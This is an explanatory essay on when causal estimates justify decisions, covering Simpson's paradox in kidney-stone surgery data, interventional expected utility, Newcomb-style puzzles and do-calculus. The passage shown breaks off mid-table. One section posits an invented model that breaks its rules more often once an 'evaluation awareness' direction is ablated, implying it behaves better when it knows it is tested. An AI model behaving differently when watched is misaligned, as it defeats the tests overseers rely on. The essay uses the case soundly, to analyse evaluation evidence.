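# When a causal estimate justifies choosing an action, including interventions inside AI models

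## What a causal estimate says and what a choice needs

A causal estimate is a claim about what would happen to one thing if somebody changed another. Examples are how many more patients would recover if hospitals replaced one operation with a different one, or how much more often a language model would refuse dangerous requests if an engineer switched off one of its parts. Causal inference is the branch of statistics that produces such estimates, and decision theory is the study of how to choose among options when their results are uncertain. Someone deciding whether to act on an estimate needs both, because a correct estimate can still fail to justify the action. The estimate may be about a slightly different action, or the action's drawbacks may outweigh its benefit.

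Most of the ideas needed to tell these cases apart fit into one old medical example.

### Two operations for kidney stones

In *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986) compared several ways of removing kidney stones. Open surgery, in which the surgeon exposes the kidney, was used on 350 patients. Another 350 had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation that removes the stone through a small puncture in the skin. A treatment counted as a success if, three months later, the stones were gone or had shrunk to less than 2 mm. Open surgery succeeded in 273 patients (78%) and the keyhole operation in 289 (83%). The keyhole operation was also much cheaper, so on these totals it looks like the better choice.

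Julious and Mullee (1994), in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, returned to the study as a case of misleading totals. Here are the same 700 patients, divided by the size of their stones:

| | Open surgery | Keyhole operation |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones (357 patients) | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones (343 patients) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

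Open surgery had better results than keyhole surgery for both small and large kidney stones, but worse results overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, though it isn't a contradiction. Bottou (2018) explains in *Confounding* that doctors tried to spare patients open surgery and its complications unless the stones were very large, so the easier cases went to keyhole surgery. Three quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with fewer than a quarter of the keyhole patients.

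The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains the reversal in terms of weights. Each treatment's overall rate is an average of its subgroup rates, weighted by the share of its patients in each subgroup, and those shares differ between the treatments. Open surgery's 78% is roughly 0.25 × 93% + 0.75 × 73%. The keyhole operation's 83% is roughly 0.77 × 87% + 0.23 × 69%. So comparing 78% with 83% largely means comparing patients with large stones to patients with small ones. If both treatments had been given to the same mix of patients, the reversal could not have happened.

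### Observing and intervening

The two ways of reading the data correspond to two different probabilities. For an action x and an outcome y, P(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases in which x occurred. For example, P(success | open surgery) is 78%, the success rate among the people whom doctors sent for open surgery. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone intervenes to set the action to x. An intervention here sets one variable from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes and leaving the rest of the system's workings unchanged.

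*Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (Zhang, Ramezani and Naeim, 2021) uses a barometer to explain the difference between observing and intervening. Rain is likely when the barometer reads low, so P(rain | low reading) is high. Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather, so P(rain | do(low reading)) is the same as the chance of rain before anyone touched the barometer. The first probability is useful for forecasting rain, but anyone deciding whether to move the needle to change the weather needs the second.

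*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) uses this notation to define a causal effect. X has a causal effect on Y if there are two values, x and x′, such that setting X to x gives a different distribution of Y from setting X to x′. Unlike correlation, this relation has a direction. If barometer readings correlate with rain, then rain correlates with barometer readings, but X can have an effect on Y without Y having an effect on X. An effect size reported as a single number is usually the average treatment effect, which *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) defines as the expected outcome under do(treatment) minus the expected outcome under do(no treatment). For two operations, it is the expected outcome under one minus the expected outcome under the other.

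### Graphs, confounders and the corrected rates

A causal graph is a diagram of variables and arrows, in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. The graph for the kidney stones has three arrows. Stone size affects which operation the doctor picks, stone size affects the chance of success, and the operation affects the chance of success:

stone size → operation, stone size → success, operation → success

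Stone size is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome. A confounder makes the two correlate even when neither causes the other.

Intervening on the operation deletes the arrow that points into it. If a hospital gave everyone open surgery, stone size would no longer influence which operation a patient got, but it would still influence who recovered. The arrows represent a set of equations, one per variable. In the notation of Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, each variable Xᵢ takes the value fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ), where PAᵢ are the variables with arrows into it and Uᵢ is everything else that affects it. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a constant and keeps all the others. Predicting its effect this way depends on the other equations staying the same. For the kidney stones, Bottou explicitly assumes that success depends on the patient's condition and the procedure through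 a function that stays the same when doctors change how they choose the procedure.

With the graph in hand, the success rate under intervention follows in three steps. Let s stand for stone size.

1. Split by stone size: P(success | do(open)) = Σₛ P(success | do(open), s) × P(s | do(open)).
2. Replace P(s | do(open)) with P(s), since the choice of operation cannot alter the stone with which the patient arrived.
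3. Replace P(success | do(open), s) with P(success | open, s). This is legitimate if, among patients with stones of the same size, nothing else influences both the choice of operation and the result.

What remains contains no do() and comes straight from the table. Small stones make up 51% of the 700 patients and large stones 49%.

P(success | do(open)) = 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 ≈ 83.3%

P(success | do(keyhole)) = 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 ≈ 77.9%

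Zhang and colleagues do the same calculation with more heavily rounded rates and get 83.2% and 78.2%. The raw totals put the keyhole operation about five points ahead, but both sets of corrected rates put open surgery ahead by about the same margin.

Statisticians call an effect identified when the available data and the stated assumptions together determine a single value for it. The effect of open surgery is identified here, given the three-arrow graph. These assumptions are called identification assumptions, and some of them can't be tested with the data. For example, Bottou points out that the availability of an experienced surgeon could easily have affected which operation a patient got, and surely affected how well the operation went. If so, there is a second confounder, the third step above fails, and a further correction might reverse the ranking again. The table doesn't record the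 surgeon, so we can't tell from it whether this happens. Random assignment would solve the problem, because a coin toss that picks the operation is unrelated to the surgeon's experience or anything else about the case. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a randomised trial is necessary when no argument from the graph allows the analyst to remove the do().

Identification is also separate from precision. Only 80 patients with large stones had the keyhole operation, and a rough 95% interval for the corrected difference runs from about one percentage point in favour of the keyhole operation to about twelve in favour of open surgery. So the reversal is weaker evidence about kidney surgery than its place in textbooks suggests. Collecting more patients of the same kind would narrow that interval, but it would not supply the missing information about the surgeons.

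### The same numbers with a different graph

Whether to split the data by a third variable depends on that variable's causal role. In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, Pearl (2013) compares a graph in which the third variable is the patient's gender, which affects both treatment and recovery, with one in which it is blood pressure, which the treatment changes and which in turn affects recovery.

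The kidney table illustrates this if we keep every number but relabel "small stones" as "low blood pressure after treatment" and "large stones" as "high blood pressure after treatment". Suppose that nothing influenced both the choice of treatment and the result. Then 270 of the 350 patients who had the second treatment ended up in the healthier row because of it, against 87 of the 350 who had the first. Comparing patients row by row would leave out the benefit of the second treatment that comes from lowering blood pressure. The totals give the right answer, which is that the second treatment is better, 83% against 78%.

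So the same data support opposite decisions, depending on which way an arrow in the causal graph points. Pearl adds that the two graphs are observationally equivalent, meaning that each can generate any pattern of data that the other can. A larger sample would therefore not help to choose between them. That choice requires outside knowledge, such as the fact that an operation does not change how large the stone was beforehand.

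An action that raises the probability of an outcome in every subgroup also raises it in the whole population, provided that the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups. Pearl calls this the sure-thing theorem, and it underlies the common intuition that a treatment cannot be better for every subgroup and worse for the population as a whole. The condition holds when the subgroups are defined by stone size, but not when they are defined by blood pressure after treatment.

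### From an effect to a choice

An identified effect gives a decision maker the probabilities. A choice also needs values. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, states the rule that joins them: choose the option x with the highest

EU(x) = Σ_y P(y | do(x)) × U(y)

where U(y), the utility of outcome y, is a number for how good that outcome is. For each option, the rule multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability under do(x) and adds up the results. The sum is the option's interventional expected utility.

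Using P(y | x) in place of P(y | do(x)) leads to absurd choices. People who have just seen a doctor are more likely than others to be seriously ill, so a person who ranked options by P(y | x) would avoid doctors to stay healthy. Pearl argues from examples like this that observed probabilities do not belong in the formula, although some philosophers dispute whether a person's own choice always counts as an intervention.

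The rule makes it easy to see how a positive effect can fail to justify an action. Charig and colleagues estimated the total cost to Britain's National Health Service at £3,500 for open surgery and £1,861 for the keyhole operation. Let V be the value, in pounds, of one successful treatment, and for the moment let success and cost be all that matters. Then

EU(open) = 0.833 × V − 3,500

EU(keyhole) = 0.779 × V − 1,861

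Open surgery costs £1,639 more per patient and succeeds in about 5.4 more patients per hundred, which comes to about £30,500 for each extra success. Whether it is the better choice depends on which side of that figure V lies:

| Value of one success | EU of open surgery | EU of keyhole operation | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | £13,150 | £13,720 | Keyhole |
| £40,000 | £29,800 | £29,290 | Open surgery |

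The effect is the same in both rows. A health service that values a success at £20,000 can accept the causal argument that open surgery works better and still rightly decline to switch to it. A full calculation would also subtract the harm from complications, which are worse for open surgery.

The set of options matters as much as the costs. Bottou points out that the choice is among policies, and gives the example of using open surgery for small stones and the keyhole operation for large ones. That policy would succeed in about 81% of patients. If V is £30,000 and each operation costs the same whatever the size of the stone, it beats giving everyone open surgery or giving everyone the keyhole operation. It is also the reverse of what the doctors did, which is a reason to doubt the equal-cost assumption. If large stones are more expensive to treat by either method, part of the £1,639 gap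 reflects differences between the patients and would disappear under an intervention. Costs are outcomes too, so the rule must use their values under do(x), as it does for success rates.

The 1986 study also included a third treatment, which breaks up the stones with shock waves from outside the body. It succeeded in 301 of 328 patients (92%) and cost £1,789, so on the raw figures it had a higher success rate and a lower cost than either operation. The 92% is again a P(y | x), because doctors had selected the patients. Still, even a precise estimate of how open surgery compares with the keyhole operation would not show that another treatment might be better than both.

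### Interventions inside a neural network

Researchers who study AI models run experiments with the same logic. A neural network turns an input, such as a question, into an output through many intermediate calculations. An activation is the numbers that a part of the network produces while processing an input. A component is any part that researchers can edit separately, such as a layer, an attention head (which moves information between positions in the text) or a direction in activation space (a pattern across many of the numbers). Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average, to see what changes. Patching replaces it with the same component's activation from a run on another input.

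The closest analogue to ablation outside computing is the gene knockout. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe two genes, in made-up data, whose activity is equally strongly correlated with a trait of an organism. Setting the activity of gene A to zero reduces the trait, because gene A is one of its causes. Doing the same to gene B has no effect on the trait, because gene B and the trait only share a cause. The correlations alone could not have shown this difference. Likewise, a component of a model may be active whenever the model refuses a request but contribute nothing to the refusal.

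Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Zhang and colleagues describe this limit, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. With a network, however, a researcher can run the same input twice, once with a component intact and once without it, and compare the outputs. The researcher also chooses the intervention, so the comparison isn't confounded by a surgeon's unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment. The remaining difficulty is working out how the result bears on the decision someone wants to make.

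One experiment can lead to two quite different decisions. In an invented example, a company's tests find that a new model breaks its rules in 1% of test tasks. Researchers then find a direction in the model's activations that seems to represent evaluation awareness, meaning the model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. They ablate the direction and rerun the tests, and the model breaks its rules in 6% of tasks.

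Suppose first that the company is considering shipping the model with that direction removed, perhaps because customers dislike a model that keeps remarking that it may be in a test. The action is then the ablation itself. It is a deployed edit, meaning a change to the model's internals that stays in the version people use. The 6% estimates P(rule-breaking | do(edit)). As long as the test tasks resemble what customers will ask for, it can go more or less directly into the expected-utility formula, where it counts against shipping the edit.

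Now suppose that the company never meant to ship the edited model and wants to know whether to release the original. The ablation is then a diagnostic edit, a change made only during a test in order to learn about the unedited model. No customer will ever meet the model that broke its rules in 6% of tasks, so 6% is not the figure for the formula. The original 1% may not be the figure either, because the jump suggests that recognising the test was keeping the rule-breaking down, and customers' requests are not tests. What the company needs is

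EU(release) = Σ_y P(y | do(release), e) × U(y)

where e is everything that the tests found, the ablation included. The do() in this formula belongs to the release. The intervention on the activations has become part of the evidence e, and it bears on the decision only through what it reveals about the model that people will actually use. Getting from e to those probabilities takes a further argument, about why the ablated model behaved differently and how the unedited one will behave in use. The experiment can be flawless as an intervention without supplying that argument.

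Someone with a causal estimate and a choice to make must therefore answer several questions. The order matters because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless.

1. Does choosing this option amount to an intervention, so that P(y | do(x)) is the right probability to use?
2. Do the data, together with assumptions that the decision maker is prepared to defend, fix that probability to a single value for each option?
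3. If they leave a range of values, does one option win across the whole range, and if none does, how should the decision maker choose?
4. Does the estimate concern the action, the outcome and the population that are actually at stake?
5. If the evidence comes from an experiment on a model's internals, what exactly did the researchers change, and what does the result establish about the unedited model?
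6. Will the edit stay in the version that people use, or did it serve only to inform a decision about the unedited model?
7. With costs and side effects counted, does the option have a higher expected utility than every alternative, including doing nothing?

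## Checking that choosing is a form of intervening

The corrected success rates for kidney surgery came from deleting the arrow from stone size to operation. That deletion is accurate for a hospital that gives every patient the same operation, but not for one that announces a preference for open surgery and lets its doctors decide case by case, because stone size would still influence who gets which operation. So do(x) fits a choice only if the causes of the choice don't also affect the outcome, except for causes the decision maker knows about and has already allowed for.

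Someone who sets a rule for other people can usually check that choosing it is a form of intervening by asking how the rule will work. The check is harder for a person who belongs to the population in the data, because whatever made the others act as they did may also influence her choice. Evidential and causal decision theorists both evaluate her options by weighting the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up, but they disagree about which probabilities she should use. Evidential decision theorists use P(y | x), the probability she would give outcome y on learning that she had taken option x. Causal decision theorists count only what the option would bring about, which many of them now express as P(y | do(x)).

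### The smoking lesion

The standard example is a fiction about tobacco. A brain lesion makes people inclined to smoke and also gives some of them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. (The statistician Ronald Fisher floated a genetic version of this idea in the 1950s. It is false of real cigarettes.) The graph is the kidney-stone graph without the arrow from action to outcome:

lesion → smoking, lesion → cancer

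Suppose that 80% of smokers have the lesion and 20% of non-smokers do. Half of the people with the lesion get cancer, and nobody else does. Cancer has a utility of −100 and the pleasure of smoking is worth 5. An evidential decision theorist calculates

EU(smoke) = 5 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = −35

EU(abstain) = −0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = −10

and advises against smoking. A causal decision theorist starts from p, the probability that this person has the lesion, which her decision cannot change:

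EU(smoke) = 5 − p × 0.5 × 100 = 5 − 50p

EU(abstain) = −50p

Smoking comes out ahead by 5 whatever p is.

The evidential figures are fine as forecasts. An insurer should put a customer's risk of cancer at 40% on learning that she smokes, and at 10% on learning that she doesn't. The causal theorist objects that a person who abstains because of these figures is acting as if abstaining could remove a lesion. But the figures would also be the right forecast for the smoker herself if the lesion leads to smoking by influencing decisions like hers. Her decision would then be evidence about whether her brain has the lesion, and the dispute is over whether that evidence should affect what she chooses.

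### Newcomb's problem

The same structure appears in a puzzle that Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. A player is shown a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Beforehand, a predictor studied her and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted she would take that box alone. The predictor is right 99% of the time.

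For an evidential decision theorist, with utility measured in dollars,

EU(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

EU(both boxes) = 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 11,000

A causal decision theorist treats the contents of the boxes as already fixed. If q is the probability that the opaque box is full, taking only that box has an expected value of $1,000,000q, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of q.

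The predictor doesn't need to be highly accurate, though high accuracy makes the puzzle more vivid. The evidential calculation favors taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the two theories conflict even if the predictor is a mediocre judge of character.

One-boxers point out that they end up rich. David Lewis, who defended causal decision theory, replied that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people, and that every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than she would have had by taking one box. He conceded that a one-boxer can consistently deny that this makes one-boxing irrational. Neither side has an argument here that the other must accept.

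### One rule applied to two different events

Meek and Glymour (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, proposed that much of this dispute is about facts. On their account, both camps can use the same formula, which weights each outcome by its probability conditional on some event, but they disagree about whether that event is the act itself or an action to bring the act about.

We can represent the person's decision by adding a variable I to the lesion graph, with an arrow from I into smoking and no arrows into I. I and the lesion are then separate causes of smoking. The causal Markov condition, an assumption that links graphs to probabilities, implies that two variables are uncorrelated if neither causes the other and they have no common cause, as long as nobody has conditioned on one of their joint effects. So P(lesion | I = smoke) equals P(lesion), and an ordinary calculation conditional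 on I favours smoking by 5. If the person believes that no such outside cause is available to her, she has to condition on smoking itself, which gives −35 for smoking and −10 for not smoking.

The resulting advice is to compute with do(x) if you believe your act will be an intervention, and to condition on the act if you believe it won't be. Pearl, by contrast, holds that anyone making a real choice should regard herself as intervening.

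People seem to think of their choices roughly as Pearl recommends. Hagmayer and Sloman report four experiments in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*. In the first two, participants chose according to the causal structure behind a scenario rather than the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, they treated choices and interventions similarly. These results are evidence about how people reason, but they don't settle whether people are right about their own choices. The paper also discusses faulty causal inferences such as self-deception, where someone acts to produce a good sign.

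The philosopher Reuben Stern agrees with Meek and Glymour that the answer depends on the causal facts, and has worked out several versions of Newcomb's problem in which those facts differ. If the predictor cannot be wrong, the player's act can have no outside cause, since any such cause would sometimes break the match between act and prediction. The player should then condition on her act and take one box. The same can be true with a fallible predictor. Suppose the predictor is right 95% of the time and errs only when the air pressure fluctuates. The player can't control the air pressure, so she can't make herself one of the exceptions.

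### Being partly confident that one intervenes

A player may also be unsure whether her choice is an intervention. In another of Stern's cases, ten of 100 players can choose independently of what the predictor has read in them, but none of the ten knows it. The predictor is right about the other 90 and, by luck, about half of the ten, so its overall accuracy is again 95%. Each player should be 10% confident that her choice is an intervention.

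The natural extension of Meek and Glymour's advice is a weighted average. Let c be the person's confidence that she is intervening. She calculates expected utility with do(x), calculates it again by conditioning on x, and weights the results by c and 1 − c. In the lesion case, smoking is better by 5 if she is intervening and worse by 25 if she isn't, so it wins when

5c − 25(1 − c) > 0

which means that c must be above about 83%. In Newcomb's problem at 99% accuracy, two-boxing gains $1,000 or loses $979,000, so c must be above about 99.9%. A player who is only 10% confident should clearly take one box.

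Stern rejects the weighted average, though, because a person can fail to intervene in more than one way. In his example, Moriah wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue. Among the children at her school, an obsession with Halloween causes both yellowish skin and being ostracised. Moriah is sure that her iron levels have nothing to do with her plan, but less sure about the obsession, which may well have given her the idea. If she is 50% confident that she is intervening, the average gives a weight of one half to conditioning on having yellowish skin. This brings in the correlation with ostracism, as intended, but also the one with fatigue, which she knows to be irrelevant.

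His replacement conditions on the intention instead of the skin colour:

EU(x) = Σ_K P(K) × V(intending x, K)

Here K ranges over the causal models the person thinks possible, and V is the expected utility of forming the intention if K is the true model. Moriah considers one model in which her intention comes from outside the graph and another in which the obsession causes it. She considers none in which iron deficiency causes it, so fatigue drops out of the sum. Ostracism stays in, to the extent that she believes the second model. A strict causal decision theorist would object to counting ostracism too, since leaving off the make-up won't cure an obsession. Stern's fix is to let evidence from a choice enter the sum only through the causes that might really be producing that choice.

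### Choosing with a crystal ball

Conditioning on I gives causal answers only while the agent knows nothing about the effects of her choice. *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (Hitchcock, 2015) extends the method to agents who know something about those effects from a crystal ball or a time machine.

Suppose now that smoking does cause cancer, but only by blackening the lungs, and that a reliable oracle tells a person that her lungs will blacken. To decide whether to smoke, she follows Hitchcock's procedure, first representing her choice as an intervention by deleting the arrows into smoking, then conditioning on the blackened lungs. Given the blackening, smoking doesn't change her probability of cancer, so she may as well smoke if she enjoys it. The order matters because the oracle is describing a world in which she makes a choice, and conditioning first would treat the prediction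 as a description of what happens if she makes none.

In Andy Egan's time-travel case, an agent can go back to the Library of Alexandria just before it burned down, either with a fleet of fire engines to save it or alone to steal one book. Hitchcock gives the outcome three values: no books survive, one survives, or all do. History rules out only the last, so bringing the fire engines is pointless, but the theft might work.

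Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* describes cases where the two steps go wrong. In one, a burglar will choose one of 1,000 houses at random tonight and break down its front door. A crystal ball shows a resident that her own front door will be lying on the ground tomorrow. She could kick it down herself, which would leave her with a sore foot. If she doesn't, the burglar will probably be the one who breaks it down. If she does, the chance that he picked her house falls back to about 1 in 1,000. Kicking down the door therefore seems to protect her very well from the burglar, although it doesn't affect which house he chooses.

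This reasoning goes wrong because the fallen door is a joint effect of the kick and the burglar, and learning about a joint effect makes its causes correlated. Stern proposes treating the foreseen event as if it too came about by intervention, which deletes both arrows into the door. The probability of a burglary is then the same whether she kicks or not, so she can avoid hurting her foot by not kicking. He argues that a causal decision theorist should want this decision, but he doesn't insist that it is the right one.

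Stern's *The Chances of Choices* gives a less fanciful version. Among underweight newborns, those whose mothers smoked do better than those whose mothers didn't, because smoking is a less dangerous cause of low birth weight than some genetic conditions. A pregnant woman who somehow knew that her baby would be underweight could mistakenly take this as a reason to start smoking. An analyst can make the same mistake without foreknowledge by restricting a dataset to underweight babies, because this also conditions on a joint effect of smoking and the genetic conditions.

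### Schwarz's objections

In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises three problems for the whole approach.

First, the required intervention may not exist. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is fallible because it has poor evidence about the player's character, and her character fully determines what she does. Nothing outside the causal graph acts on her choice, so do(one box) doesn't correspond to anything that could happen, yet she still has a decision to make. Schwarz adds that robots also face decisions, though hardly anyone thinks their choices are independent of prior causes.

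A different problem arises if something outside the graph does act on the choice, but the player has no control over it. Imagine that random electromagnetic fluctuations in her muscles sometimes make her take one box. They are technically interventions, since they break the link between her character and her act. But it would be odd for her to evaluate one-boxing by supposing that her arm is about to twitch.

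The third objection is quantitative, and Schwarz takes it from Stern's *Interventionist decision theory* (2017). An agent can be certain that her choice has no effect on an outcome, yet the two can still be correlated in her beliefs because she is unsure of the underlying chances. Let I = 1 be an intervention to smoke and O = 1 be cancer, and suppose the agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses, H1 and H2. I = 1 and O = 1 each have a chance of 0.9 on H1 and 0.1 on H2, and they are independent on both hypotheses.

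1. Before she considers her choice, her probability for cancer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.
2. If she supposes that I = 1, H1 becomes more likely, since H1 gave that choice a high chance. By Bayes' theorem her probability for H1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9.
3. Her probability for cancer given I = 1 is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

By the same arithmetic, her probability of cancer is 0.18 if she intervenes not to smoke. If cancer has a utility of −100, smoking looks 64 units worse than abstaining, even though under every hypothesis she takes seriously, her choice has no effect on whether she gets cancer. Representing the choice as an intervention did not remove the spurious correlation.

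Stern's solution is to evaluate each option separately within each causal model, and then to average using the probabilities that the models had before the choice:

EU(x) = Σ_K P(K) Σ_y P(y | do(x), K) × U(y)

In the example, this gives cancer a probability of 0.5 under either option. The idea comes from Lewis's 1981 causal decision theory, which averages over "dependency hypotheses", complete accounts of how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. Brian Skyrms stated a similar theory in terms of chances.

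Schwarz then argues that once the average is in place, the do() operator is unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, one hypothesis is that the opaque box is full and the other is that it is empty. Under each hypothesis, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, even if the agent simply conditions on her act. Smoking likewise comes out ahead under each hypothesis in the lesion case. If the agent has the lesion, smoking gives −45 and abstaining gives −50. If she doesn't, smoking gives 5 and abstaining gives 0. So the theory of Lewis and Skyrms gives the causal verdicts without assuming that anyone intervenes, and causal models are still useful for spelling out the hypotheses.

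This resembles the kidney-stone calculation, where K was stone size and we also averaged over something settled before anyone chose an operation. Someone who follows Schwarz still needs causal knowledge to identify the factors the option cannot affect, which are the ones that belong in K.

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to save the original proposal in another way. He suggests that a choice is genuine only if the chances beforehand favour no option over the others. H1 and H2 would then have to give I = 1 the same chance, so choosing would be no evidence for either, and the 0.82 would go back to 0.5. He also describes how two-boxers who admit that they are probably predictable could reply that norms of choice apply only to genuine choices, so they should choose on the assumption that their choice is genuine. But this requirement is demanding. As Stern acknowledges, people come to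 decisions already inclined by genes, upbringing and personality, so on a strict reading they would rarely be choosing at all.

### The evidential reply

Evidential decision theorists need not accept the −35 and −10. Vassend explains in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (2022) that sophisticated versions of the theory hold fixed whatever confounds the act and the outcome. The best-known is Ellery Eells's "tickle defence". If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, a person deciding whether to smoke can notice whether she has the craving. Let r be her probability of having the lesion given what she notices. Her choice gives no further evidence about the lesion, so r is the same whether or not she smokes, and conditioning on the act gives 5 − 50r for smoking and −50r for abstaining. The evidential theorist now recommends smoking by the same margin of 5.

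The defence works only if the agent's evidence accounts for the correlation. Stern describes a predictor who responds both to the player's inclination and to whether she will follow through on it. Noticing the inclination then doesn't settle what the predictor did, so the act remains informative. Vassend worries more generally that if evidential theorists may use any reasoning they like to justify their probabilities, the difference between the two theories vanishes.

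Huber, in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, welcomes something close to that result. He proves that, in causal models without loops, the probabilities after an intervention are ordinary probabilities conditional on a proposition richer than "x happens". That proposition amounts to the claim that everything that would be true if an intervention made x happen is true. On this view, Meek and Glymour's causal decision theory is a kind of evidential decision theory in which the agent uses all her evidence, normally including the information that she brings the act about herself. The proof doesn't establish whether a Newcomb player has that information in the sense required, so the factual question about her choice remains open.

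### Choices that undermine their own support

Causal decision theory has its own difficulty when an agent's choice is evidence about the situation the agent is in. Allan Gibbard and William Harper illustrated this in 1978 with an old story. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death follows an appointment book, written in advance from predictions of where each person will be. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. He dies if Death is waiting in the city he chooses, and survives otherwise.

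Say that survival is worth 100, the journey costs 1, and the book is right 99% of the time. Let q be the man's probability that Death is waiting in Aleppo. By causal reasoning,

EU(Aleppo) = 100 × (1 − q) − 1

EU(Damascus) = 100 × q

If he starts with q at 0.3, Aleppo is worth 69 and Damascus 30. But as he becomes convinced that he will go to Aleppo, he should expect the book to list Aleppo. Once q reaches 0.99, Aleppo is worth 0 and Damascus 99. So he decides to stay in Damascus, q falls to 0.01, and Aleppo is again the better option, at 98 to 1. Philosophers call this decision instability, because settling on either option changes the beliefs that made it look best. Richard Jeffrey calls an option ratifiable if it still looks best to someone who is confident of having chosen it. Neither option here meets that condition.

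Evidential reasoning is stable in this case. Staying is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1 and fleeing is worth 0 after the fare, so the man stays. Some causal decision theorists say he should keep deliberating until his beliefs stop changing. That happens at q = 0.495, where the two cities are equally good and he may pick either. He could do much better by letting a coin decide, if the book could not predict the toss. He would then have an even chance of survival, worth 49.5 after the expected cost of travel. The coin helps here, as in a randomised trial, because it replaces whatever was driving both the choice and the prediction.

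Egan's best-known case is less symmetrical. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without psychopaths, but she cares much more about staying alive. She is fairly sure that she isn't a psychopath, but she also believes that only a psychopath would press the button. If she regards pressing as an intervention, it gives her no evidence about whether she is a psychopath, so she should press if her initial probability of being one is low enough. Most philosophers think that she shouldn't. Stern's approach also implies that she shouldn't, on the ground that an agent with these beliefs is certain that she is not intervening. As a precaution, anyone using do(x) can check that the option still looks best given the beliefs they would have after deciding on it.

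### Which decisions the dispute affects

In most everyday decisions, the choice tells the decision maker nothing new about the causes of the outcome. Someone who has seen the forecast learns nothing more about the weather by deciding to take an umbrella, and a committee that chooses an operation for future patients learns nothing about their kidney stones from its own vote. In such cases, P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) agree once the probabilities account for everything the decision maker knows, and it doesn't matter which decision theory she holds. The two probabilities differ only if the choice would still tell her something about a cause of the outcome.

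That can happen in ordinary work. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug partly on the basis of symptoms that she never writes down and may not consciously notice. Half of her patients have a severe form of an illness and half have a mild form. She gives the drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Severe cases | Mild cases |
|---|---|---|
| Recover with the drug | 40% | 80% |
| Recover without the drug | 25% | 85% |

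Her records contain only prescriptions and recoveries. In them, 48% of patients who had the drug recovered, compared with 73% of those who did not. Someone who ranked the options by these figures would withhold the drug, making the same mistake as in the smoking-lesion problem. Recovery would be 60% under do(drug), where everyone gets the drug, and 55% under do(no drug), where no one does.

Prescribing to everybody would still be a mistake, even though 60% of patients recover under that rule and 55% recover if the doctor prescribes to nobody. When she feels inclined to prescribe, the patient has an 80% chance of being a severe case, and the drug raises the chance of recovery from 37% to 48%. When she feels inclined not to, the chance of a severe case is 20%, and the drug lowers the chance of recovery from 73% to 72%. If she follows her inclinations, 60.5% of her patients recover, slightly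 more than under either uniform rule. Her inclination is a tickle in Eells's sense. If she notices it and counts it as evidence about the patient, causal and evidential theorists give her the same advice. If she can't tell what she is inclined to do until she has done it, they disagree. An evidential theorist who knows only that 48% of treated patients and 73% of untreated patients recover would have her withhold the drug from patients who need it.

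For a health authority, the right forecast depends on how much discretion the doctor would keep under a new policy. If the authority makes the drug compulsory, severity no longer influences who gets it, and 60% is the right forecast. If it issues a guideline that favours the drug, doctors will still respond to what they see. The authority is then intervening on the guideline and not on the prescriptions, so it needs the probability of recovery under do(guideline), which depends on how doctors react. A more basic problem is that the 60% and 55% came from a table that splits the patients by severity, which the doctor's records don't mention.

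## Showing that the effect can be computed from the data

In the doctor's records, 48% of treated patients and 73% of untreated patients recovered. If severity influences her prescriptions as just described, the drug raises the recovery rate by 5 percentage points. Now suppose instead that she prescribed by tossing a coin, and that the drug lowers patients' chance of recovery from 73% to 48%. Half of her patients would again get the drug, and the records would show the same recovery rates. So nobody can learn from those records alone whether the drug raises the recovery rate by 5 points or lowers it by 25, however many patients she treats.

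Other measurements can sometimes make up for an unrecorded confounder, so analysts need a way to tell, before they estimate anything, whether the variables they have are enough. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) proposed do-calculus for this purpose, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(). If an analyst can use the rules to turn P(y | do(x)) into an expression with no do(), the effect is identified, and that expression is the formula for computing it from the data.

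### Blocked paths

Each rule applies only if certain paths in the causal graph are blocked. A path is a chain of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Whether a path makes the variables at its ends correlate depends on what lies between them and on what the analyst conditions on. (To condition on a variable is to compare only cases in which it has the same value.)

| Pattern along the path | B blocks the path if the analyst |
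|---|---|
| A → B → C | conditions on B |
| A ← B → C | conditions on B |
| A → B ← C | does not condition on B or on anything that B affects |

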